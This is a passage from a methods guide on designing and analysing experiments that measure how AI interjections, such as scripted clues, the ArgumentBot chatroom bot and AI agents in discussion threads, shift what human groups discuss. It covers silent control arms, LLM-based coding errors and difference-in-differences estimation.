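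That answer is exact only if the first clue has no lasting effect on discussion of the octopus. By segment 2 the scripted teams have heard both the hex clue and the octopus clue, so the difference from the silent teams reflects both. It also includes any effect of the interruption itself, since a voice breaking into a conversation may change its course whatever the words are.

Researchers have to record when the AI would have spoken in the silent groups, so that those conversations have segments to compare with the others. They also need to decide what to tell the silent groups. Teams that expect clues may put off a hard curse until one arrives, so teams that expect no help may behave differently for reasons other than the missing clues.

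The two uses of silence work well together, though the puzzle experiment had neither. An experimenter could randomly assign some groups to hear nothing from the AI all session and make a new random draw at each speaking point for the rest. Comparing the silent groups with the others would show the effect of the AI as a whole, and the draws would show the effect of each mention.

### ArgumentBot

The largest test with a silent arm is the chatroom study by Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*. They preregistered both of its experiments, putting their hypotheses on record in advance. The first, in July 2024, had 1,786 participants, and the second, in December 2024, had 2,611. All were UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants.

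To build the bot, the researchers asked 66 experts from politics, academia and civil society about AI in healthcare and turned the answers into a list of 38 arguments. Groups of four or five people then discussed for ten minutes whether healthcare should use AI. At minutes 2, 5 and 8, a language model compared the chat with the list and picked an argument that nobody had made. The bot, called Alex, posted it as a question beginning "Have you considered", with a one-sentence explanation, and did not ask anyone to reply.

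The researchers randomly assigned each group to a condition. In both experiments, some groups had no bot, some saw a bot named "Alex" and some saw one named "Alex (Moderator)". The second experiment added the names "Alex (AI Moderator)" and "Alex (AI Participant)". After removing the bot's messages, they used GPT-4o to count how many different arguments from the list each person made.

With all versions of the bot combined, this count rose by 0.244 standard deviations in the first experiment (*p* < 0.001) and by 0.107 in the second (*p* = 0.026). A standard deviation was about two and a half arguments, so the bot added roughly 0.6 arguments per person in the first experiment and 0.3 in the second. The table gives each version's effect, followed by the average number of different arguments per group.

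| | July: effect per person | July: arguments per group | December: effect per person | December: arguments per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bot | | 14.7 | | 15.4 |
| Alex (Moderator) | +0.332 | 16.2 | +0.231 | 17.4 |
| Alex | +0.158 | 16.2 | −0.011, not significant | 16.2 |
| Alex (AI Moderator) | | | +0.152 | 16.6 |
| Alex (AI Participant) | | | +0.060, not significant | 16.4 |

The moderator result replicated, but the result for plain "Alex" was significant in July (*p* = 0.006) and not in December (*p* = 0.859). The two estimates for "Alex" differ by about two standard errors, so chance in either experiment may explain the difference. The paper's summary that groups with the bot made 8 to 13% more arguments fits the moderator versions, but in December, groups with the two participant versions made only 5 to 6% more.

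Without an AI label, "Alex (Moderator)" beat "Alex" in both experiments, by 0.174 and 0.241. But the chatroom highlighted the moderators' messages in orange and left the participants' messages plain, so we can't tell whether people responded to the title, the colour or both. With an AI label on both, the moderator's lead shrank to 0.082 and was not significant.

Calling the bot an AI made no significant difference. The AI moderator scored 0.079 below the ordinary moderator (*p* = 0.573), and the AI participant scored 0.080 above the ordinary participant (*p* = 0.568). These results don't show that the label has no effect. The standard error for the moderators was about 0.06, so the data are compatible with a label that lowers the effect by as much as 0.20, which is most of the ordinary moderator's 0.231. In the December experiment, a bot openly labelled as an AI moderator still increased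 the number of arguments compared with no bot (*p* = 0.013).

The bot had no effect on how evenly people shared the conversation, but it made them feel slightly less well represented, contrary to the researchers' prediction. The representation score combined three questions about whether participants felt that the discussion represented their own views, let them speak freely and included marginalised groups. The score fell by 0.085 standard deviations in July, which was not significant, and by a significant 0.150 in December. The December fall was significant for every version of the bot except plain "Alex". People in all four December bot conditions also felt that opportunities to contribute were less equal, but no similar effect appeared in July.

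Vuk and colleagues suggest that the bot's arguments often didn't fit the current exchange and came across as intrusions. The conversations were also short, at ten minutes, and many participants complained about the time limit. Adding three topics to a conversation that already feels rushed could plausibly make people feel they had less room to speak, even if their share of the comments stayed the same.

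### Did people take up the bot's arguments?

The count covers every argument on the list, so it does not isolate uptake, which is when people discuss the specific argument the bot introduced. Two excerpts the researchers published show why this matters.

In one excerpt, the bot suggests that AI is good at spotting rare symptoms. A participant replies that AI "will have much larger databases" and could replace a nurse in detecting problems, and another asks about mass unemployment among nurses. The bot's message seems to have led, through these replies, to job losses, which is a different argument on the list. In the other excerpt, the bot raises the difficulty of fitting AI into existing healthcare systems, and the next person answers somebody else. A single message from the bot could therefore add several arguments to a group's discussion or none.

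The group totals don't show whether people repeated the bot's arguments. The bot introduced three arguments, and in July, groups with the bot made about 1.5 more arguments than groups without it. People may have repeated half of the bot's arguments and changed nothing else, or they may have ignored its arguments but thought of new ones of their own. The survey answers hint that people can notice new arguments without repeating them. In December, plain "Alex" produced the largest rise in people's sense of having met new arguments (0.293), but no rise in the number of arguments they made.

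The right baseline for uptake of the bot's argument is uptake of the other arguments the group had not yet made, because the bot chose only from arguments with zero mentions. Suppose that by minute 5 a group has made 10 of the 38 arguments, and the bot picks one of the other 28. Across many such groups, people later make the bot's argument in 40% of cases. If they later make 18% of the other missing arguments, the bot's effect is about 40 − 18 = 22 percentage points.

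The ten arguments that the group had already made are poor controls. Mentions of them are likely to fall as the conversation moves on, whereas mentions of the missing arguments start at zero and cannot fall. Suppose mentions of the old arguments drop from 2 each to 1, mentions of the bot's argument rise from 0 to 0.6, and mentions of the other missing arguments rise from 0 to 0.25 each. Using the old arguments as controls gives 0.6 − (−1) = 1.6 extra mentions, while using the other missing arguments gives 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35.

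Each control also needs the same amount of time. An argument the bot introduces at minute 2 has eight minutes to catch on, but one it introduces at minute 8 has only two. Some items on the list also overlap, such as the speed of diagnosis and its timeliness. If the bot mentions one, people may take up the other, so the unmentioned item is a bad control.

### Use a random number generator

The other missing arguments are fair controls only if the one the bot introduced was chosen at random. ArgumentBot's language model was prompted to pick a missing argument "randomly", but language models are bad at this. Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, asked six models for random numbers 75,600 times in total and found that they often gave nearly the same answer every time. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal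 Large Language Models*, told seven newer models to choose at random among equivalent options. In some cases, a model chose one option 97% of the time instead of 25%. These models were not allowed to reason before answering, so models that do may perform better. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) found that models writing multiple-choice questions also failed to spread the right answers evenly across positions when told to.

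If the model favoured the same few arguments in every discussion, the harm would be limited, though the study would provide little evidence about the rest. Favouring arguments that suited the conversation would be worse, because people were most likely to reach those by themselves. The complaint that the bot's arguments didn't fit the discussion is mild evidence that the model didn't do this, but nobody has tested it.

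Asking the model to write and run its own random-number code does not reliably remove bias from its choices. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), Gemini models remained strongly biased when they did this. Telling them to start the generator from the current time helped, at least with the model that followed the instruction best, but the researchers expected biases to return if many draws happened at once, as they would in a chatroom experiment with dozens of simultaneous groups.

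The language model can list the missing arguments, and separate software can then draw one with a random number generator. *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) develops a way to make models' own choices more random, but still describes an external generator as an efficient source of unbiased draws where one is available. The software should save the full list, each argument's probability of being drawn, and the result. It should also draw an argument in the same way for each silent group, without posting it. Researchers could then compare how often people make an argument after the bot posts it with how often people in the silent groups make the argument drawn for them.

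Vuk and colleagues have not published such a comparison. The July 2025 version of their paper charts how many groups made each argument in each condition, but does not separate out the arguments the bot introduced. They promise to release the data only when the paper is published, and the University of Zurich's list of Gilardi's publications showed no journal version in September 2026.

Researchers could still answer the question if the data include full chat logs. They could run the original model and prompt on the logs of the groups without a bot, up to minute 2, to see which argument the bot would have introduced. Any tendency of the model to pick certain arguments would then affect both sets of groups in the same way. Minute 2 gives the cleanest test because by minute 5 the bot's first message has already changed the conversation.

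## Measuring what the group talks about

Someone has to decide which remarks refer to a topic. If they apply a different standard after the AI has spoken, the study can find a false effect or miss a real one, even with random assignment.

### From a list of topics to a count

Researchers should list the referents before they see any data. Most of the list came from the puzzle itself, and in a product meeting it might come from the agenda. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (Egami, Fong and colleagues, 2018) describes two problems with choosing categories after reading the transcripts. Researchers may pick the categories on which the groups happen to differ, and so mistake noise for an effect. One group's result also comes to depend on what other groups heard, because those groups' transcripts shaped the categories. If nobody can list the topics in advance, researchers can develop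 the categories on some groups and use the remaining groups to estimate the effect.

Coders can't guess every term for a referent beforehand, so they have to compile the terms from the transcripts and then go back to the beginning to count them. Team 19 linked "heartbreak" to the quadruple bypass only after the third clue, so a coder working in a single pass might have skipped the earlier uses. The count would then have jumped after the clue even if the team used the word no more often than before.

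The transcript needs a speaker and a time for every remark, and the AI's words need to be removed before topic mentions are counted. Automatic transcripts also need checking, since the software may transcribe the ordinary words in an AI's script more accurately than a team's nicknames. Coders then mark each remark that refers to a listed topic, following written rules for pronouns and for repeated mentions within a remark.

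A second coder should independently code at least a random sample of the transcripts, without knowing which groups heard the AI or what it named. Riedl and colleagues used a single coder. The evidence for blinding comes mostly from medicine. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 review, concludes that trials probably overestimate benefits when the people assessing outcomes know who got the treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible difference when objective and subjective outcomes are combined, but exaggerated effects for subjective outcomes alone. Coding transcripts also involves subjective judgements, such as whether "it" means the contract.

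Blinding coders to the treatment is hard in conversations, because a remark like "why does it keep saying that?" reveals the treatment. Removing timestamps and shuffling the segments helps, but coders still need some earlier remarks to tell what "it" refers to.

Researchers also have to fix the time window in advance, because otherwise they could choose the window that gives the result they want. Suppose a team would have mentioned the contract nine times in the next ten minutes anyway, starting in the fourth minute. If the assistant mentions it first, the team still mentions it nine times, but seven of those mentions come in the first two minutes. The measured effect is 7 extra mentions over two minutes and 0 over ten. Both results are correct, because the assistant changed when the team discussed the contract but not how much.

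*What Changes When the Interlocutor Is an AI?* (2026) found that language learners reused sentence patterns from an AI partner at twice the rate they did from a human one (0.16 against 0.08). But the AI had also offered them more patterns to reuse, so the researchers repeated the comparison within windows of a set number of turns, a set time and a set number of patterns. Learners reused patterns from the AI at a higher rate in every window.

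### Four ways to code

| Method | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | Software counts listed words | Pronouns, unlisted nicknames and roundabout descriptions |
| Human coding | People read each remark in context | Little in principle, but coders get tired, disagree and may guess the treatment |
| Language-model coding | A model compares each remark with the list of topics | References that depend on earlier remarks, if the model sees only one at a time |
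| Text embeddings | A model turns each remark into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings | Which topic people are discussing, unless researchers add a further step |

For most studies, the best compromise is probably a language model that sees the surrounding conversation, with people checking a random sample.

Embeddings can show whether a group's language moves towards an AI's. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) uses them to track how far people's expressions moved towards those of AI agents over 40 rounds of paired conversation. But a team that replaces "the Acme deal" with the AI's term, "supplier agreement", would probably also move towards the AI, without discussing the contract any more than before.

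Embeddings also leave the analyst many choices. In their customer-service study, Riedl and colleagues compared written answers from people who had used a formal chatbot with answers from people who had used an empathetic one. The main comparison of embeddings found no significant difference (*p* = 0.442). They then compressed the embeddings in 40 ways and tested each version, and the smallest *p*-value was 0.043. Combining the 40 tests gave a *p*-value of 0.142 by one method and 0.00004 by another. The 0.142 is more believable, because the second method assumes the tests are independent and all 40 used the same answers.

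### Errors that depend on the AI's wording

Suppose a keyword list catches every use of the assistant's term but only 60% of mentions in the team's own words. The team mentions the contract ten times before the assistant names it and ten times after, using the assistant's term in half of the later mentions.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Real mentions in the team's own words | 10 | 5 |
| Real mentions in the AI's term | 0 | 5 |
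| Mentions the keyword list catches | 6 | 3 + 5 = 8 |

The count rises by a third, even though the team discussed the contract no more than before. Control topics such as the office move don't correct this, because the team hasn't picked up an easily spotted new word for them. A silent arm doesn't correct it either, because those teams never hear the AI's term and their count stays at 6.

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated this kind of error with 10,000 invented patient records in which a drug's true effect on the log odds of side effects was 1.0. A coder that was right 85% of the time and made its errors at random gave an estimate of 0.62. A second coder was right 94% of the time but missed 30% of the real cases among untreated patients and only 3% among treated ones, and it gave an estimate of 1.43. A coder that catches the AI's term more easily than the team's makes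 the same kind of error as the second, so it can exaggerate the AI's effect even when its overall accuracy is high.

A language model can agree well with human coders and still misestimate a treatment effect. Yang and Wang used eight language models to re-mark essays from a school literacy trial in which human marks had shown an effect of 0.44. The models' marks gave effects between 0.19 and 0.35. The model that correlated best with the human markers (0.73) gave a fairly low estimate, while one with a correlation of 0.65 came closest to the original effect.

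Older software has the same problem. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) examined a toxicity classifier that was 92% accurate. The classifier's labels produced a link between a comment's likes and its toxicity that did not appear when people labeled the comments. Of the 48 studies the paper reviewed, only one reported correcting for such errors.

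### What 80% agreement leaves open

In *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's coding of 100 randomly chosen comments. They agreed with the model in 80% of cases and noticed no argument that it repeatedly miscoded. The paper does not report agreement separately for groups with and without the bot. About a quarter of participants were in groups without it, so perhaps 25 of the 100 comments came from those groups, too few to compare error rates.

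A small difference in error rates would matter. Suppose the December groups averaged 19.3 different arguments whether or not they had the bot, and GPT-4o detected 80% of them in groups without the bot and 84% in groups with it. The averages would then be 15.4 and 16.2, the published figures for groups with no bot and groups with plain "Alex". Explaining the 17.4 for "Alex (Moderator)" in the same way would require a detection rate of 90%, which is less plausible.

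There is some reason to suspect that GPT-4o's coding accuracy differed between conditions. The bot took its messages from the same list that GPT-4o used for coding, and the prompt asked for arguments "explicitly mentioned" in a comment. Somebody who has just read the bot's message about "reliability" may repeat the word, which makes the match easy. Somebody in a group without the bot might make the same point by saying that machines don't have bad days, which is harder to match. GPT-4o could also miss more arguments in groups with the bot, because the prompt supplied one comment at a time, and a short reply to the bot may make no sense by itself. To detect a four-point difference reliably, the researchers would have to check about 1,500 arguments from each condition.

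### Correcting the count

People can code a random sample of segments and use it to correct the machine's count for all of them:

corrected average = machine average for all segments + average of (human count − machine count) in the sample.

In the keyword example, people would find ten mentions in each period. Adding 4 to the count before the AI mention and 2 to the count after it gives 10 both times and removes the false effect. The sample has to be large enough to correct the two periods separately, because a single correction for all segments would add 3 to both counts and leave the false rise of 2.

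*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) describes prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning, two methods that apply this idea to regressions. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) lists software for both. For the human check, *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) offers blind audit sheets and a protocol for using a language model as one of the two readers. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) recommends measuring errors separately for each category, which here means for each topic as well as each period.

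Correcting for errors in machine coding makes real effects harder to detect. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31% of hypotheses. Corrections brought false positives down to the expected rate but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points. Using just 100 human-coded texts and no machine codes kept false positives to around 10%.

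Current models are probably better at coding text, but researchers can still try several and report the one that gives the result they want. Baumann and colleagues found that choosing among models and prompts could produce a significant result for 94% of the hypotheses where no effect existed. They recommend registering the model and prompt in advance.

### Mentions, share, any mention or speaking time

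Even if every mention is coded correctly, the result depends on the outcome measure. Suppose the team mentions the contract five times in the ten minutes before the assistant names it and five times in the ten minutes after, while total talk about the six issues falls.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of the contract | 5 | 5 |
| Mentions of all six issues | 30 | 20 |
| Contract's share | 17% | 25% |

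The contract's share rises by eight percentage points without any added discussion of the contract. The assistant may still have kept discussion of the contract from declining with everything else. Mentions of the other five issues fell from 5 each to 3, so difference-in-differences gives an effect of 2. This effect represents two mentions the team would otherwise have lost, but a reader who sees only the share could easily mistake them for extra discussion.

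The 0.35 from the puzzle experiment is also based on shares, so a clue could have raised it just by reducing talk about the other curses. The rise in the raw counts makes this less likely.

*Any mention* is a yes-or-no outcome. It keeps one person who says "contract" fifteen times from dominating the result, but it counts a passing remark the same as a long argument. It is useless for a topic that every team mentions in every segment and works best for neglected topics, such as the arguments that ArgumentBot introduced.

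*Speaking time* includes all of a three-minute discussion in which people name the contract once and then say "it". But coders have to decide where the discussion starts and ends, and slow speakers add time without adding content. In a text chat, researchers can count words instead of seconds.

Mentions per minute is usually the best main outcome. Researchers should also report the total amount of talk, so readers can see whether the group talked more about the AI's topic or less about the others.

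### Repetition, questions and complaints

People may also mention a topic without discussing it. Suppose the assistant says that the supplier agreement is still unsigned, and the team then makes the ten remarks below. The table shows how they are coded under three rules. "AI's term" counts remarks containing "supplier agreement". "Any reference" counts remarks that refer to the agreement in any words. "New content" counts only remarks that add something about the agreement, excluding repetition, questions about what the AI meant and complaints about the AI.

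| | Remark | AI's term | Any reference | New content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Supplier agreement still unsigned, it says." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | "What does it mean by supplier agreement?" | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | "The Acme deal, I think." | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | "I wish it would stop interrupting." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | "Legal wants a lower liability cap." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | "Acme won't sign with a lower cap." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
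| 7 | "Then let's offer them a longer term." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | "Is the office move still in May?" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | "Yes, the lease starts on the first." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | "I'll ring Acme about the cap tomorrow." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | **Total** | **2** | **7** | **4** |

Suppose four of the team's previous ten remarks were about the contract, and all four called it "Acme" and added new content. The change is then +2 for the AI's term, +3 for any reference and 0 for new content. The assistant got the team to mention the contract more, but the increase came entirely from remarks working out what the assistant had said.

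"New content" is the hardest rule to apply. Coders could reasonably disagree about remark 3, which explains what the AI meant but also tells the team which contract is at stake. They also have to apply the rule the same way before and after the AI speaks. If a colleague's "which deal?" counts beforehand but "what does it mean?" doesn't count afterwards, the study will underestimate a real effect. It makes sense to report both "any reference" and "new content".

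Coding remarks by what they do in the conversation can also make the count depend less on vocabulary. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* (2026), which compares online communities in different languages, codes each reply as agreeing with the opening judgement, challenging it, adding something neutral or asking for details. Bare acknowledgements need a code too. In *Fluency Without Evidence* (2026), some students replied "I understand" to an AI assistant and then went straight to an unrelated question.

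Riedl and colleagues tried leaving out talk about the AI in their customer-service study. After using the chatbot, participants described the work to an interviewer. Each remark shared 3.00 words on average with what the participant's own chatbot had written, compared with 2.79 for a chatbot in the other style (*p* = 0.0185). The difference remained after the researchers used a language model to find remarks that referred to the AI and removed them (*p* = 0.021), so people were not just quoting the chatbot. This test measured wording, though, and the same check on attention could give a different result.

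### Breadth in the hybrid discussion experiment

Some studies measure how varied a discussion is, without tracking particular topics. In November 2026, Chakraborty and colleagues ran a four-day online discussion of Thanksgiving memories with 221 students from a marketing course. Of the nine threads, three had only people, three included generic AI agents and three included agents with personas based on Reddit users. The platform sent each new student to the thread with the fewest participants. Each AI thread had four agents, and after every two human comments the software gave a randomly chosen agent a chance to reply. The agents' comments were not labeled as AI, but the researchers told all students in the consent form that AI might take part.

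The researchers turned the first 15 human posts in each thread into embeddings and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair:

similarity(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|),

where *a* and *b* are the lists of numbers for two posts. Fifteen posts make 105 pairs, and a lower average means a more varied discussion. The average was 0.40 in the human-only threads, 0.30 with generic agents and 0.31 with persona agents. Human-only threads concentrated on football and Friendsgiving (a Thanksgiving meal with friends), while the AI threads had more about games, movies and other holidays.

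This does not show that people took up the AI's topics. The similarity might stay at 0.40 even if an agent mentioned movies and everyone switched from football to movies. If the agents asked each student about their own story, the posts could become more varied without anyone adopting a topic from the AI.

The researchers' own simulations, in which AI agents continued real Reddit threads, show the difference between breadth and topic. Making female personas more likely to speak in technology discussions barely changed the similarity, from 0.447 to 0.452, but raised the share of topics with no match in the other versions of the discussion from 44% to 53%.

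The fall in similarity may also come partly from people replying directly to the AI. One student wrote that the family dog had eaten the Thanksgiving meal, a generic agent asked whether any dinner was left, and the student continued the story. Such replies make a thread more varied, and they made up about 16% of human comments with generic agents and 12% with persona agents. Excluding them from the similarity calculation would give a better measure of spillover.

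The share of students who posted and got no reply fell from 63% to 27% with generic agents and 21% with persona agents, but this counts replies from the AI. Students replied to each other 0.48 times per person in human-only threads, 0.35 times with generic agents and 0.50 times with persona agents, so there is little sign that the AI got people to talk to each other more.

Students in a thread read each other's posts, so one early post about football could make the whole thread more uniform. For similarity, the experiment therefore has nine independent observations, one per thread, rather than 221. Chakraborty and colleagues report no significance test for the difference in similarity. If the AI agents had no effect, random assignment of threads to conditions would still give all three human-only threads higher similarity scores than all six AI threads one time in 84. For a comparison with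 only one kind of agent, the figure would be one in 20.

The nine threads give tentative evidence that AI agents can make a friendly discussion more varied. To find out whether the agents redirected the discussion, the researchers could record the topic of each AI comment and count how often people mentioned that topic afterwards, leaving out replies to the AI. They would also need to estimate how often people would have mentioned it without the AI comment, because the agents chose what to say after reading the thread.

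## Estimating the effect with difference-in-differences

Once the coding is done, the researcher can arrange the counts in a table with one row for every combination of group, topic and segment. Twenty teams, five curses and seven segments make 700 rows. The table must include rows with zero mentions, because a topic dropping out of the conversation is part of the evidence. The puzzle experiment's regressions used one row per mention, so a curse that a team ignored for a whole segment had no row for that segment.

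A basic model for such a table is

*Y*(g,k,s) = β Named(g,k,s) + α(g) + α(k) + α(s) + ε(g,k,s)

where *Y* is the number of times group *g* mentions topic *k* in segment *s* (or mentions per minute, if segments differ in length). Named is 1 if the AI named that topic to that group at the start of that segment, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient β estimates how many extra mentions an AI mention produces, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained.

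The three α terms are fixed effects that remove constant differences between groups, topics and segments. They don't account for one team returning repeatedly to the price while other teams ignore it, or for most teams reaching the octopus curse about halfway through. Those patterns need paired effects, which are separate terms for every combination of two, such as a group and a topic or a topic and a segment.

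| Paired effect | What it removes | When researchers can add it |
|---|---|---|
| Group by topic | One team's lasting interest in one topic | When teams have segments both with and without an AI mention of the topic |
| Group by segment | One team's livelier or quieter stretch | When the AI names some topics in a segment and not others |
| Topic by segment | The usual order in which teams reach topics | When teams differ in what they hear in a segment, through rotation, random draws or a silent arm |

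Each addition changes what β measures. With group-by-segment effects, β compares the named topic with other topics in the same meeting over the same minutes. These effects absorb any change in the team's total talk, so the model can't show whether the AI made the team talk more overall. With topic-by-segment effects, β compares teams that heard the octopus clue in segment 2 with teams that didn't. If the script is fixed and there is no silent arm, every team hears the clue then, so β can't be estimated.

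A model with all three paired effects is a *triple difference*. *Complex Diff-in-Diff Designs*, a textbook chapter, describes the calculation as eight averages and seven subtractions. Suppose that in the three-curse puzzle the AI instead speaks only once, to name the octopus at the start of segment 2, and that this adds three mentions.

| | Octopus | Average other curse | Difference between changes |
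|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that hear the AI | 4 → 11 | 6 → 4 | 7 − (−2) = 9 |
| Silent teams | 4 → 8 | 6 → 4 | 4 − (−2) = 6 |

Subtracting 6 from 9 gives the correct effect of 3. The control topics alone would have given 9.

### Parallel trends in a conversation

When the only controls are other topics, parallel trends means that mentions of the octopus would otherwise have changed by the same number as the average for the other curses. Conversations often break this assumption. People tend to discuss topics one at a time, so mentions of one rise as mentions of another fall, and the team can stop discussing a topic as soon as they settle it.

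The triple difference needs a weaker assumption, which lets each topic follow its own course as long as the gap between the octopus and the other curses would have changed by the same amount in both sets of teams. *Supplemental Appendix for Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) sets out this condition for policies that apply to only part of a state's population. In a conversation experiment, randomly assigning teams to the silent arm makes this condition hold on average.

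Assuming that both topics would gain "as many mentions" can also cause trouble when one starts out more common. Suppose a team mentions the contract ten times and the office move twice, then gets livelier and mentions both twice as often. The contract gains ten mentions and the office move gains two. If the assistant named the contract in between, difference-in-differences gives an effect of eight mentions even if everybody ignored the assistant. A proportional model compares growth rates instead, and correctly finds no effect because both topics doubled.

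This problem is stricter for shares, because they can't go below zero. Suppose the contract's share of talk falls from 30% to 15% in silent groups, and starts at 10% in groups with the AI. Subtracting the same 15 points gives an expected share of −5%. *Compositional Difference-in-Differences* (Boussim, 2025) avoids this by assuming that odds change by the same factor in both sets of groups. In the silent groups, the odds of a mention being about the contract fall from 0.43 to 0.18, a factor of 0.41. Applying that factor to the groups with the AI gives an expected share of 4.4%.

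Methods that use ratios or logarithms fail when a count is zero. Boussim suggests adding a small amount to every count, but for neglected topics the estimate depends heavily on the amount chosen. A rise from 0 to 3 becomes a 31-fold increase if the researcher adds 0.1 and a fourfold increase if the researcher adds 1. Poisson regression, which models proportional changes in counts directly, is usually safer.

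### Plots and placebo mentions

One check is to look at the minutes just before the AI mention. Researchers set the clock to zero at each AI mention, count human mentions of the named topic in each minute, subtract the average count for the control topics, and average the results over all the AI mentions. The invented figures below show three patterns that could appear in a plot of these averages.

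| Minutes from the AI mention | −3 | −2 | −1 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI redirects the team | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The team was getting there anyway | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| The AI picks up what the team has just started discussing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

Comparing the three minutes before the assistant speaks with the three minutes after gives a positive estimate in every row (0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 mentions per minute). Only the first row is flat beforehand and jumps at zero. The plot can still be misleading, because the third row looks almost the same as the first if the supplier's e-mail arrives ten seconds before the assistant speaks.

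With few teams, data from the minutes before the AI mention will be noisy, and a test may find no significant trend because it could not have detected one. *A Practical Guide to Counterfactual Estimators for Causal Inference* (2021) therefore reports an equivalence test beside the usual one. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than the researcher considers acceptable. A small, noisy study will often pass the usual test but fail the equivalence test.

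*Placebo mentions* are invented AI mentions that the researcher runs through the same analysis. The estimate should be close to zero, because nobody heard anything. For example, the researcher could pretend that the AI spoke a few minutes earlier than it did, using only data from before the real mention. But if teams tend to turn to the octopus at minute 20 anyway, and the clue always plays then, a placebo at minute 15 will give an estimate close to zero and the real estimate will still be wrong.

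It is better to use placebo mentions in silent teams, set at the time the clue would have played. In the three-curse example, they give an estimate of 6 instead of 0, which shows that there is a problem and how much to subtract.

### When one topic takes time from the others

Suppose a team mentions each of its six issues five times in ten minutes and has time for exactly 30 mentions. The assistant names the contract, and mentions of it rise to 10 in the next ten minutes. The extra five have to replace something, so the other issues fall to 4 each. Without the assistant, every issue would have stayed at 5. The true effect on the contract is therefore 5, but difference-in-differences gives

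(10 − 5) − (4 − 5) = 6.

The estimate counts the displaced talk as part of the effect. In general, if there are *K* topics and the named one gains δ mentions, the others lose δ/(*K* − 1) each on average, and

estimate = δ + δ/(*K* − 1) = δ × *K*/(*K* − 1).

With six topics, the estimate is 20% too high, with three it is 50% too high, and with two it is double the true effect. These figures hold even if the losses fall unevenly on the other topics, provided the researcher uses all of them as controls.

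Total talk is rarely fixed, since a team can also make room for a topic by giving up silence or small talk. If a fraction *d* of the extra talk replaces talk about the other tracked topics, the estimate is δ × (1 + *d*/(*K* − 1)). Dividing by *K*/(*K* − 1) corrects it only if *d* is 1, and researchers usually can't estimate *d* from a study without silent periods.

Shares are an exception because they always add up to 100%, so, as Boussim notes, whatever one category gains, the others collectively lose. In the example, the contract's share rises by 16.7 percentage points and the other shares fall by 3.3 points each, so the estimate is 20 points, which is 6/5 of the contract's rise. The same factor would apply even if total talk had grown.

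Because the shares sum to one, the average change in the other shares is always the change in the contract's share, divided by *K* − 1, with the sign reversed. The control topics therefore add no information, and difference-in-differences on shares within a meeting is a before-and-after comparison multiplied by *K*/(*K* − 1). The other shares can't reveal whether the contract was next on the agenda. The puzzle experiment's 0.35 probably reflects a change in share from before a clue to after it. If so, the control curves did little to rule out that teams were about to reach the topic anyway.

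A silent arm solves the problem. In the example, silent teams would mention every issue five times in the second period. Compared with them, the teams where the AI spoke mention the contract five more times and each other issue one time fewer. A regression can estimate both differences if it has two treatment variables, one for the topic the AI named and one for the topics it left out when it named another. The regression must omit group-by-segment effects, because they would absorb the difference between speaking and staying silent.

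The triple difference uses the silent arm but still doesn't remove displacement. *Triple Difference Designs with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2025) points out that the treatment may also affect the comparison subgroup, in which case the estimate is the difference between the two effects. Here that difference is 5 − (−1), which is 6 again.

Researchers should report total talk and decide beforehand whether they are asking about the amount of talk on a topic or its share of all talk, because the two effects can have opposite signs. Using his method, Boussim estimated that early voting in the 2008 US presidential election raised the Republican vote by 2.1% but lowered the Republican share by 1.2 percentage points, because other parties gained more. In a meeting, someone who wants the contract settled will care how much discussion it gets, while someone who worries that the assistant is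 crowding out discussion of the price will want to know what happened to the other issues.

### Topics the AI has already named

A topic that the AI named in segment 1 is a poor control in segment 2. In the full three-curse script, the hex clue opens segment 1 and the octopus clue opens segment 2. Suppose each clue adds three mentions in its own segment and none afterwards, with no displacement.

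| | Teams with the script | Silent teams |
|---|---|---|
| Computer hex | 11 → 4 | 8 → 4 |
| Octopus | 4 → 11 | 4 → 8 |
| Duel | 4 → 4 | 4 → 4 |

The average of the hex and the duel falls by 3.5 in the scripted teams and by 2 in the silent ones. The triple difference is therefore (7 + 3.5) − (4 + 2) = 4.5, although the octopus clue added only 3. Part of the fall in talk about the hex is due to the first clue wearing off, but the calculation counts it as an effect of the second clue. Using only the duel as a control gives the correct answer, (7 − 0) − (4 − 0) = 3.

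If the hex clue's effect had lasted at full strength, the hex would have gone from 11 to 7, and the estimate would have been right even with the hex included. Including a topic the AI has already named makes the estimate wrong when the effect on that topic changes over time, which nearly always happens in conversation.

Economists know this problem from *staggered* policies, such as a law that states adopt in different years. *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife* (2026) gives an example with three regions, in which A adopts a policy early, B adopts it later and C never does. Comparing B with A before and after B adopts the policy is a "forbidden comparison", because A already has the policy throughout. Comparing B with C is fine. In the puzzle, A is the hex, B is the octopus and C is a topic the AI never names.

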